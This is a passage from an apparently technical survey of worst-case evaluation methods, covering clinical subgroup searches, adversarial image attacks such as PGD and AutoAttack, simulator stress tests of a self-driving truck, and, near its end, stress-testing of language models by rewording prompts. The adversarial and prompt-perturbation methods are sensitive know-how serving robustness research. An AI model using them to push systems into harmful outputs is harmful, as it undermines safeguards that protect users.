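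$$P(\text{fixed}) \times P(\text{shifting} \mid \text{fixed}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{shifting, fixed})$$

Only the middle factor changes. The method keeps the same share α of each kind of patient, as defined by the fixed variables, and chooses the patients whose shifting variables give the highest expected loss. Each kind of patient therefore has its own cut-off η.

In a hypothetical set of 200 emergency patients, half are young and half are old, and doctors order a laboratory test for half of each age group. The system errs on 10% of the young patients with a test and 4% of those without, and on 30% of the old patients with a test and 20% of those without. If both age and testing can shift, the worst half is all the old patients, with an error rate of 25%, which measures the effect of an older population. If the age mix stays fixed, the worst half is the tested patients of both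 ages, with an error rate of 20%, which measures the effect of more testing.

For the sepsis model, Subbaswamy and colleagues searched the records of 10,000 patients from the first hospital. Of the worst 39% of patients, 23% had a test, the same share as at the second hospital. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for this subset and within its 95% confidence interval.

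This check is useful because few studies compare a worst-case estimate with what happened at a real site. But it is only one comparison, between two hospitals in the same network, and high accuracy is easy to achieve when a disease is rare. Only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would have been right 97.9% of the time.

The search also suggested a cause of the errors. In smaller and worse subsets, being tested was a weaker sign of sepsis. The model would therefore do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. A second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering, held up better, especially in subsets of a tenth or less. But even on its worst subsets of every size, the first model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score.

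Li and colleagues argue that the proof contains an error and that the method does not properly correct for mistakes in the model of the loss. If they are right, the confidence intervals may be unreliable, but the idea of holding some variables fixed is unaffected.

### Describing the shift with a few numbers

Fixing some variables doesn't guarantee a plausible result. Suppose doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and an evaluator holds disease status fixed while looking for the 20% of patients on whom the model performs worst. The search can select only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, as if a hospital tested everyone except the sick. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows that this implausible result is the worst case in a simulated example for any share below 27%.

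Their alternative is to describe the shift by numbers added to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that something happens. Adding 1 to every patient's log-odds of being tested raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% among the healthy and from 73% to 88% among the sick. Testing becomes more common, but sick patients are still tested more often. An evaluator who expects the two rates to change separately can use one number for each group and limit both.

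To calculate the loss after such a shift, the evaluator can weight each case by its new probability divided by its old one. This works badly when the weights are extreme. Suppose 10 of 1,000 healthy patients had a test, and the evaluator wants to imitate a hospital that tests half of them. Each tested patient then counts 50 times, and the ten together carry half the total weight. The estimate is about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted patients.

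Thams and colleagues avoid the weights with a second-order approximation, which describes the loss near the original data by its slope and curvature:

$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here δ is the list of numbers that describe the shift, $L(0)$ is the loss on the original data, $g$ contains the slopes and $H$ the curvatures. The evaluator can estimate $g$ and $H$ from how the loss varies with the shifting features in the existing data. For example, if older patients have higher losses, the slope for age is positive. Standard algorithms can then quickly find the δ that makes this expression largest within a limit on its size.

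The approximation is accurate only for small shifts. Suppose half of all patients have a test, and the system errs on 14% of those patients and 6% of the others. The slope is 2 percentage points per unit of δ, and the curvature is zero. At δ = 1 the approximation gives an error rate of 12%, close to the true 11.8%. At δ = 3 it gives 16%, compared with the true 13.6%. An error rate of 16% is impossible here, because the rate would be only 14% if every patient had a test.

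### A test on generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the approximation on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They used an image generator that could produce faces with chosen attributes, such as glasses, a beard or baldness. They could then generate new images after each shift and measure the true loss, which is rarely possible with real data. They used 31 numbers to describe how the attributes could shift.

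They drew 100 test sets and searched each one twice, once with the approximation and once by optimising the weights directly.

| | Approximation | Direct reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy under the worst shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| True accuracy under that shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Average time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 test sets. Direct reweighting predicted a larger fall in accuracy, but the shift it found was milder because its search favored shifts where a few heavily weighted images made the estimate unreliable. Both methods were equally accurate when estimating the loss for the shift chosen by the approximation, so the weights harmed the search more than the estimate.

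In one typical result, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests that the classifier relied on hair and lipstick. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

The experiment's conditions were favourable because the researchers knew every attribute and how the attributes depended on each other. The method can change how often bald women appear, but not what they look like.

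### Which method to use

| Method | What the evaluator specifies | When it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst subpopulation | Features and a smallest share α | Nobody knows which groups will grow | It can combine groups that would never grow together |
| Worst subpopulation with some variables fixed | Fixed features, shifting features and α | A practice may change while the population stays the same | It can produce absurd behaviour if α is small |
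| Shift described by a few numbers | The features that shift, how they shift and a limit | People understand the change and expect it to be small | It becomes inaccurate for large shifts |

The first method is a good place to start with a new system because it requires the fewest assumptions about the cause of a shift. If its curve of loss against subpopulation size stays nearly flat, the evaluator has found no weak group large enough to detect with the chosen features. If the curve rises steeply, the evaluator needs to find out who is in the worst subpopulation.

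### Turning the worst subset into readable groups

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes AFISP, a method that turns a list of the patients a model performs worst on into short descriptions, which are more useful to a doctor. AFISP first finds the worst subset of each size and selects the largest one on which performance is unacceptable. It then trains a second classifier to tell the patients in that subset from everyone else, using rules such as "has anaemia and lung disease". Finally, it tests the model on every patient who fits each rule and keeps the rules that describe a group with clearly poor performance.

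The researchers, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They built the model to imitate one that 19 hospitals have used. The data covered 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features. The model's chance of ranking a patient who deteriorated above one who did not was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%.

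AFISP found 13 weak groups. The worst, at 0.81, was patients with both anaemia and an unspecified lung disease. Nine of the 13 descriptions used more than one feature, so an evaluator checking one feature at a time would have missed those nine groups.

An older method, SliceFinder, checks every combination of up to two features. It examined 34,716 combinations and flagged 748, many of which covered nearly the same patients. In a simulation with one planted weak group, SliceFinder found the group in 94.6% of runs and AFISP in 83.4%, though with 50 runs the difference could be due to chance. SliceFinder is the safer choice when there are few features, but checking every pair becomes impractical as the number of features grows into the thousands.

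For the worst group, adding training data from similar patients at other hospitals closed much of the gap. This fits with the results of Pfohl and colleagues, who found that training methods designed to help the worst group rarely beat ordinary training and therefore suggested collecting more or better data instead.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

All of these methods need recorded features. Images and text often come with few or none, so researchers have developed ways to find weak groups from the data alone. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a group as one whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are similar to each other. Without the similarity condition, a set of unrelated errors would qualify. The search needs data held out from training, because modern models make few mistakes on their training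 data.

The usual approach is to use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then group images with similar lists. Bissoto and colleagues grouped chest X-rays this way. In one group, the classifier was right 91% of the time but caught only 15% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Enlarged hearts were rare in that group, so the 91% accuracy hid the misses.

Recorded features explained some of the groups. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. But two groups linked to such devices had similar descriptions and very different detection rates (15% and 39%). Nothing in the records explained the difference, so a radiologist would have to look at the images.

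Finding a group with only 61% accuracy is not very surprising, because the classifier's own predictions helped to form the groups, and any group made up almost entirely of positive predictions is likely to contain many false alarms. A worst-case mix also requires types of patient that could become more common at another hospital, and this group may not correspond to one.

An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), found a group of 738 images on which accuracy was only 5%. In photographs of skin lesions, the groups it found corresponded well to lesion size and colour. The second finding is more useful because clinics can differ in the lesions they see.

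*HiBug2* (2025) points to evidence that methods which group first and describe later often produce groups with nothing clear in common. It starts from named visual attributes instead. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, go further and use a model that first predicts named concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Their method has three steps:

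1. Change each predicted concept to "present" or "absent" and measure how much the final answer changes, to find the concepts most responsible for errors.
2. Group the misclassified cases by the model's predictions for those concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that do most to determine which cases belong to it.

To test the method, Konforti and colleagues used datasets with known weak groups. From the groups each method found, they took the one that best matched a known weak group and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to that weak group. On photographs of birds against land or water, their method averaged 8.3 out of ten for one version of the model. Domino, the next best method, averaged 6.2, and the others averaged 2.5 or less. On pictures of cats and dogs, one older method did equally well for one of the two versions.

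The descriptions can correct a wrong guess about the cause of a model's errors. Land birds in front of water are a standard example of a group that image models misclassify, yet this model classified about 80% of them correctly. In one group of errors, the model had also labeled the bird as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

This test was easier than real use because the labelled concepts included the features that defined the weak groups, such as the background. An evaluator who doesn't know the weakness may not have a label for it. The groups also contain only errors, so they have no meaningful error rate. To get one, the evaluator has to find all the cases that fit a group's description, including those the system got right. The evaluator can then use that description as a feature in the worst-subpopulation formula.

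Where labels are missing, people can supply some of them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an algorithm chooses examples and asks a person whether each belongs to a suspected weak group. In experiments on detecting toxic comments, it could identify such groups with as few as 2% of the labels.

### When the records change instead of the people

Reweighting assumes that cases with the same recorded features will keep the same average loss after the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If customers use the service less, more of them will cancel. But a software fault can also record active customers as inactive, and those customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

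The two changes can look identical in the data. Leest and colleagues simulated each one and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. They compared reweighting to optimal transport, which assumes that only the records have changed, and to assuming that the score stayed the same. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

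| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded active customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the customers had changed, but worse than doing nothing when the fault was involved. Leest and colleagues propose a method that uses the company's software logs to identify the fault, reproduces it in older data with known outcomes, and reweights for any change in the customers. This generally gave better estimates, at least for faults that the logs revealed.

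They aimed to estimate present performance, but a search for the worst mix relies on the same assumption. An evaluator should therefore check that the next site records its data in the same way before trusting the result. For example, a blood pressure of zero may mean a dying patient at one hospital and a missing measurement at another.

### Cases that the data lack

Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has emergency department data and wants to know how a model will do in intensive care. Some events happen only in intensive care, so no reweighting of emergency patients can represent them. Similarly, AFISP could not detect that a model fails on people with HIV if the test data included none.

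A group's absence from the data is also weak evidence that it is rare elsewhere. If a random sample of 1,000 patients from one hospital includes nobody with a certain condition, probably fewer than about 0.3% of that hospital's patients have it, but at a specialist clinic the share could be 50%. Having a few cases helps only slightly. If the system is right about all four patients in a group, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 50%.

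A model can also do well under every reweighting of its test data and still fail when the inputs themselves change, for example because a new scanner produces blurred images. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) cites earlier studies that found this, and proposes a measure that allows both kinds of change at once. The measure finds the smallest combination of new weights and altered cases that raises the loss above a chosen limit.

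## Searching for hard cases by changing inputs, generating data and simulating

When the test data lack a kind of case, the evaluator has to create examples of it. Depending on the system, this can mean altering images, generating new ones, shifting a whole population or running a simulator. Some of these cases will never occur in use.

### The worst small change to an image

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the red, green and blue in each pixel. In the most common test, the evaluator lets each number change by at most a small amount ε, such as 8, and looks for the permitted change that raises the classifier's loss the most. People barely notice changes of this size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as

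$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the change, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's internal settings and $L$ is the loss.

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so trying even just the largest increase and the largest decrease of each would take $2^{3072}$ attempts. Evaluators instead follow the slope of the loss. The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent or PGD:

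1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction and speed at which the loss would change if each number rose slightly.
3. Raise every number with a positive slope by a fixed step, and lower every number with a negative slope by the same step.
4. If a number has gone past the limit, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
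5. Repeat many times, then start again from other random images and keep the most damaging change.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Suppose a number starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 3. If the slope stays positive, the number goes to 103, 106 and then 109, and the projection moves it back to 108. An older method takes one step of 8, which works only if the slope at the original image holds all the way to the limit. Both methods need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, so searches for harmful text prompts work differently.

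Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and reached very similar losses every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much worse changes, though they could not rule out a few isolated ones.

### How a weak search flatters a model

Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right and for which the search found no damaging change. If a damaging change exists but the search misses it, the image still counts as a success. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and it rises as the search gets weaker.

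Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two common reasons for a weak search. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck well below the highest loss, and the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, can vanish when the classifier is very confident.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 10 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and converts these scores to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for dog. If the developer multiplies every score by 20, the classifier still gives the same answer to every picture. But the probability of dog is now about 1 in $10^{87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so the search has no direction to follow and the classifier looks robust.

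Croce and Hein found this problem in a published classifier, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the search work. They also proposed a loss that such scaling cannot affect:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The top of the fraction is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The bottom is the highest score minus the third highest. Multiplying all the scores by 20 multiplies both the top and the bottom by 20, so the loss stays the same.

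### From broken defences to standard suites

Many early defences, by accident or design, hid the gradient without removing the weakness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways to do this. A defence can include a calculation that has no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient differs each time, or chain so many network evaluations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on hidden gradients, and it developed ways around each type.

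Evaluators needed a search that did not depend on the skill or goodwill of whoever ran it, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four searches. Two are versions of gradient ascent that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best image so far. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth uses the classifier's outputs instead of gradients, so hiding the gradients does not stop it.

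On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10%. In a separate comparison, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the best fixed step size, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under cross-entropy loss and 50.5% under a new loss. Choosing the step size automatically lowered these figures only to 54.0% and 48.5%.

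Recent classifiers are less sensitive to the choice of search. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with changes to the images limited to 4 out of 255.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | After 100 steps of gradient search | After AutoAttack |
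|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The weaker search overstates robustness by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points, with the largest error for the least robust classifier, but the classifiers' ranking stays the same.

### Where image testing stands in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best score of 75.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8, and 62.1% on ImageNet, with a limit of 4. These two classifiers are right on 93.6% and 78.8% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% and 91.0%. Classifiers that are robust to tiny changes are therefore still less accurate on unaltered images. The newest classifier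 on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score can still mean either a strong defence or a weak search. They built a pool of newer searches and used the most damaging result for each image as a reference. When the limit applied to each number separately, as in the examples above, AutoAttack came within 2% of the reference for all 13 classifiers held back for testing. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, it fell short by as much as 6%. The true worst case may be worse than the reference, which is only the most damaging result the pool could find.

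The paper's combinations of searches use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the classifier for each image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. With 12,000 passes, they matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 classifiers under the first kind of limit and on 12 under the second.

The choice of ε may matter more than these differences. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε as a limit on the overall size of the change to an input, 17 of 20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking. This is another reason to report results at several severities.

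### Searching for images that divide classifiers

Tiny changes to pixels reveal only a small part of the errors a classifier might make. Reznik and colleagues instead searched the inputs of an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search adjusted 130 numbers, including two that control the blend between a pair of categories such as lion and golden retriever. In each round it generated 22 pictures and moved towards those on which two robust classifiers disagreed most confidently. Because the search used no gradients, it would also work on a classifier that the evaluator can reach only over the internet, as long as the classifier's scores are available.

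Sixty people then judged 1,008 of these images, choosing between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers agreed with them between 49% and 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it may seem, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so their average agreement has to be 50%. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

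The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Evidently, a classifier can be robust to small changes and still draw the line between lions and dogs in a different place than people do. It is unclear how often this would matter in use, because the images are odd blends from only eight categories.

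### Moving a whole dataset

The test bench in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* finds the closest population in which a chosen feature has a new average. For each original record $y$, it computes a new record

$$T(y) = \arg\min_x \left\{ \|x-y\|^2 - \lambda\,\Phi(x) \right\}$$

The first term penalises large changes. $\Phi$ is the quantity whose average should change, and the evaluator adjusts $\lambda$ until the average reaches its target. If $\Phi$ is a person's age, the solution adds $\lambda/2$ to everyone's age. Equal changes give the smallest penalty because each change is squared. For example, to raise the average age of two people by ten years, making both ten years older gives an average penalty of 100, while making one of them twenty years older gives 200. If $\Phi$ is the square of a feature, the solution multiplies everyone's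 value for that feature by the same factor.

One experiment used 48,842 census records and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. As the average age rose, the models predicted high incomes for more people, until the average was close to 50. The largest shifts in age or education changed nearly 10% of the predictions. Many of those changes may be right, because better-educated people tend to earn more.

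Changes in brightness are easier to interpret, because they don't change what kind of object a picture shows. A small neural network sorted pictures of clothes into ten categories with 91% accuracy. Almost 20% of its answers changed on the brightest version of the pictures, while darkening them had little effect. The paper gives no accuracy for the altered pictures, but these figures put it between about 71% (if every changed answer had been right before) and 89% (if the changes corrected all the original mistakes) for the brightest version. On those pictures, the network recognised fewer sandals and sneakers and labelled more items as ankle boots.

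The bench requires only 21 predictions per record for each feature tested. It shows the effect of a shift that the evaluator has chosen but does not search for the highest loss, so a harmful combination of features can go unnoticed unless someone thinks to try it.

### Generated medical images

Adding the same amount to every pixel is a crude imitation of a new X-ray machine. A generator that has learned from real scans can make a more faithful one. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, a study from Imperial College London, trained generators to change the scanner or the patient's recorded sex. (The same approach could in principle change a patient's age, but the study did not try this.) The method has three steps:

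1. Encode an image as a list of numbers that captures what is particular to it, given its known scanner and the patient's sex.
2. Replace the scanner or the sex with another.
3. Rebuild the image from the same list of numbers. Ideally, the result shows the same patient's chest as another machine would have recorded it.

The researchers tested two sets of image classifiers. One set detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and was trained on images from one make of scanner or from patients of one sex. The other rated breast density in mammograms and was trained on images from one scanner model. Each set included three architectures, and the researchers trained every version three times from different random starting points.

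They then measured how much each classifier's performance changed on generated images and compared this with the change on real images from the other scanner or sex. They matched the real images to the original test set by diagnosis and, for chest X-rays, by age. For comparison, they tried five simple changes, including brightness, contrast and blur.

| What changed | Correlation with real change, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Generated images got the direction right |
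|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

Generated images also came closest to the size of the real change in nine of eleven comparisons, but they clearly underestimated the drop for one mammography scanner. The simple changes mostly suggested that a new scanner would do little harm.

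A hospital choosing between two classifiers needs to know which will cope better with a new scanner, and a high correlation does not prove that the test can predict this. The chest X-ray results for scanners combine one change that lowered performance with another that raised it, so a test can get a high correlation by predicting only the direction of each change. The study also reports a rank agreement of 0.49 for scanners, where 1 means the test put the results in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated. If every classifier did worse on one scanner and better on the other, predicting the directions correctly would by itself give about 0.53. The test may therefore have ranked classifiers facing the same scanner no better than chance.

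The evidence is stronger for the other chest X-ray experiments. Rank agreement was 0.70 for sex and 0.83 for both changes together, higher than correct directions alone could produce.

The real images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the study did not test performance at new hospitals. The generators were trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses. An evaluator can therefore use this method when a new scanner has produced plenty of unlabelled images but few labelled ones. It does not work for a scanner that has not produced any images yet. Radiologists had not checked whether the generated images were realistic.

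Simple changes to inputs remain useful because they are quick and cheap to run. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built an AI agent that picks changes from a list of 22 to suit where a hospital will use a model, then runs them. An audit takes less than ten minutes on a laptop and costs under $0.50. For a leading melanoma classifier, the audit found that modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The agent's summary described this as one missed melanoma in three, but a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.47 misses more than half, so someone should check the numbers behind such a report before acting on it.

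### Why plain simulation is too slow for rare failures

A driving system's failures depend on a sequence of events, so evaluators usually look for them in a simulator. The obvious method is to draw traffic, weather and sensor errors at random, run the simulation many times and count the collisions. If the true failure rate is $p$, the relative error of the estimate after $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

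Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. They would produce about 100 failures, and a random count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. In the truck experiment described below, a run took about 47 seconds, so 10 million runs would take one machine about 15 years and cost about $157,000 at the experiment's rate of $1.20 an hour.

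Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability the evaluator uses instead, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}] \cdot \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Each failure counts as its weight $p(x)/q(x)$, and each safe run counts as 0. Suppose a car crashes only in dense fog, which occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs, and crashes in 1% of those. The overall crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator simulates only fog, each crash gets a weight of 1/1,000, and about 9,900 runs give the same 10% error as 10 million random ones.

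The estimate can be too low if the evaluator doesn't know all the conditions that cause failures. If the car also crashes when the sun is low, simulating only fog will miss those crashes, and the results will show no sign of a problem. Adaptive methods therefore adjust $q$ in rounds, moving it towards the failures found so far. In numerical examples, the method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) accurately estimated probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000 with relatively small samples.

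Another approach, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, one run in ten might bring two vehicles within 20 metres of each other, and one in ten of those might bring them within 10 metres. Five such steps reach a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator can estimate each step with far fewer runs than it would take to estimate the rare event directly.

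If the aim is only to find failures, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate their probability. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this falsification and notes that it usually covers only a limited part of the conditions that lead to failure. One such method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second AI system by trial and error to disturb the driving system until it crashes. The reward at each moment is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn a lower reward. A run that ends without a crash brings a large penalty, which grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. The second system learns to look for the most probable disturbances that cause a crash.

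### An experiment on a commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two of the methods to the driving software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Torc supported the work and employs some of the researchers.

In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The noise grows with distance, and along the road its standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres away. The researchers treated this as the worst noise that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor. A sensor that meets the specification should therefore do no worse.

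The first method was adaptive stress testing. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, started with 500 random noise sequences and kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. It trained a generator on those, drew 500 new sequences from it and trained again. Each method had 1,000 training runs, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 hours for the diffusion method. The table shows results from the evaluation runs that followed.

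| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Time | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | 26 h 14 min | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5 h 32 min | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 3 h 53 min | $0.52 | −1,491 |

Random sampling found no failures in 2,000 runs, although it used more runs and more hours than either of the other methods, even counting their training. This result shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.15%. A simple driving model crashed in 40% of random runs, so the commercial software was much harder to make fail.

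Stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion method, but most of them probably involve noise that a sensor within the specification would never produce. If the logarithms are natural ones, its noise was less likely than the diffusion method's by a factor of about $10^{600}$, though some of that gap may come from runs of different lengths. The stress-testing collisions also tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method's collisions were more varied, and their noise was about as likely as that in the random runs.

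The diffusion method found nine collisions. Five were failures of the driving software, and avoiding the other four would have required braking harder than the truck can. Ten more runs were near misses.

Warner and colleagues then looked for common patterns in 300 collisions from stress testing. They reduced the noise sequences to a few typical ones, which caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Engineers can work on these patterns, but part of each one came from the search itself. The noise had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left to cause a crash, but it first shifted it to the right, which served no purpose.

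A weak search can mislead here, as it does with images. In trial runs, stress testing caused collisions 96% of the time at one learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) and 3% of the time at rates a few times higher or lower. An evaluator who had tried only one of the other rates might have concluded that the truck was fairly safe.

The experiment covered one kind of manoeuvre in one simulator, and nobody has checked whether the same noise would cause a collision on a real road. The 94.6% and 3.1% also don't estimate how often the truck would normally crash, because they are rates under noise chosen to cause crashes and the researchers did not use importance weights to correct for that.

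### When the simulator is at fault

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several ways driving tests produce misleading failures. According to an analysis it cites, the scoring of the Carla Leaderboard, a widely used simulator benchmark, counts many failures that the tested car did not cause and misses some kinds of accident that could happen on real roads. Other tests push the surrounding vehicles to extremes without considering what the tested car could handle. Counts can also mislead. One group of 52 scenarios contained only four that were really different, and the rest varied only in objects irrelevant to how the car drives.

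A search makes such problems worse because it goes wherever the score is highest. If a simulator lets a car pass through a barrier or brake impossibly hard, a good search will find and exploit that error, which random testing would rarely come across.

### Cost, realism and typical failures

| Method | Cost | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on images | Thousands of passes through the classifier per image | Low, unless someone is attacking the system | A weak search makes a fragile classifier look robust |
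| Shifting a dataset's average | 21 predictions per record for each feature | Medium: the average is plausible, but related features stay the same | Impossible people, or sensible changes in prediction that look like errors |
| Simple image changes | Minutes, and under $0.50 | Low for a new scanner, higher for bad lighting | They miss most of the harm |
| Generated images | A generator trained on a very large set of scans | High for scanners it has seen | The generator makes the change too mild, or adds flaws of its own |
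| Search in a simulator | Hours of computing, plus the simulator itself | Only as good as the simulator and its model of noise | Unavoidable crashes, noise that never occurs, or errors in the simulator |

How realistic test data needs to be depends on whether the system faces attackers. An attacker who can alter an image will choose the most damaging change, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. A system that faces only accidents and new equipment needs tests weighted by how likely each condition is. For a chest X-ray classifier in a hospital where nobody can tamper with the images, generating images that simulate a different scanner is a better use of the evaluator's time than searching for the most damaging pixel changes.

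## Finding the worst case for language models

The prompt a user gives a language model can be any text a person can type, so nobody can list all the possible prompts, and the gradient search used on images doesn't work directly on words. Most models also pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different answer on a second try. People use these models so heavily that even very rare failures happen regularly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million is one that the model should refuse but is likely to comply with. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

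### Rewording the question

One natural allowed set contains every wording of a question that keeps its meaning. Someone has to produce those wordings and check them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from eight published benchmarks in four ways:

- Word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces.
- Padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.
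- Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote.

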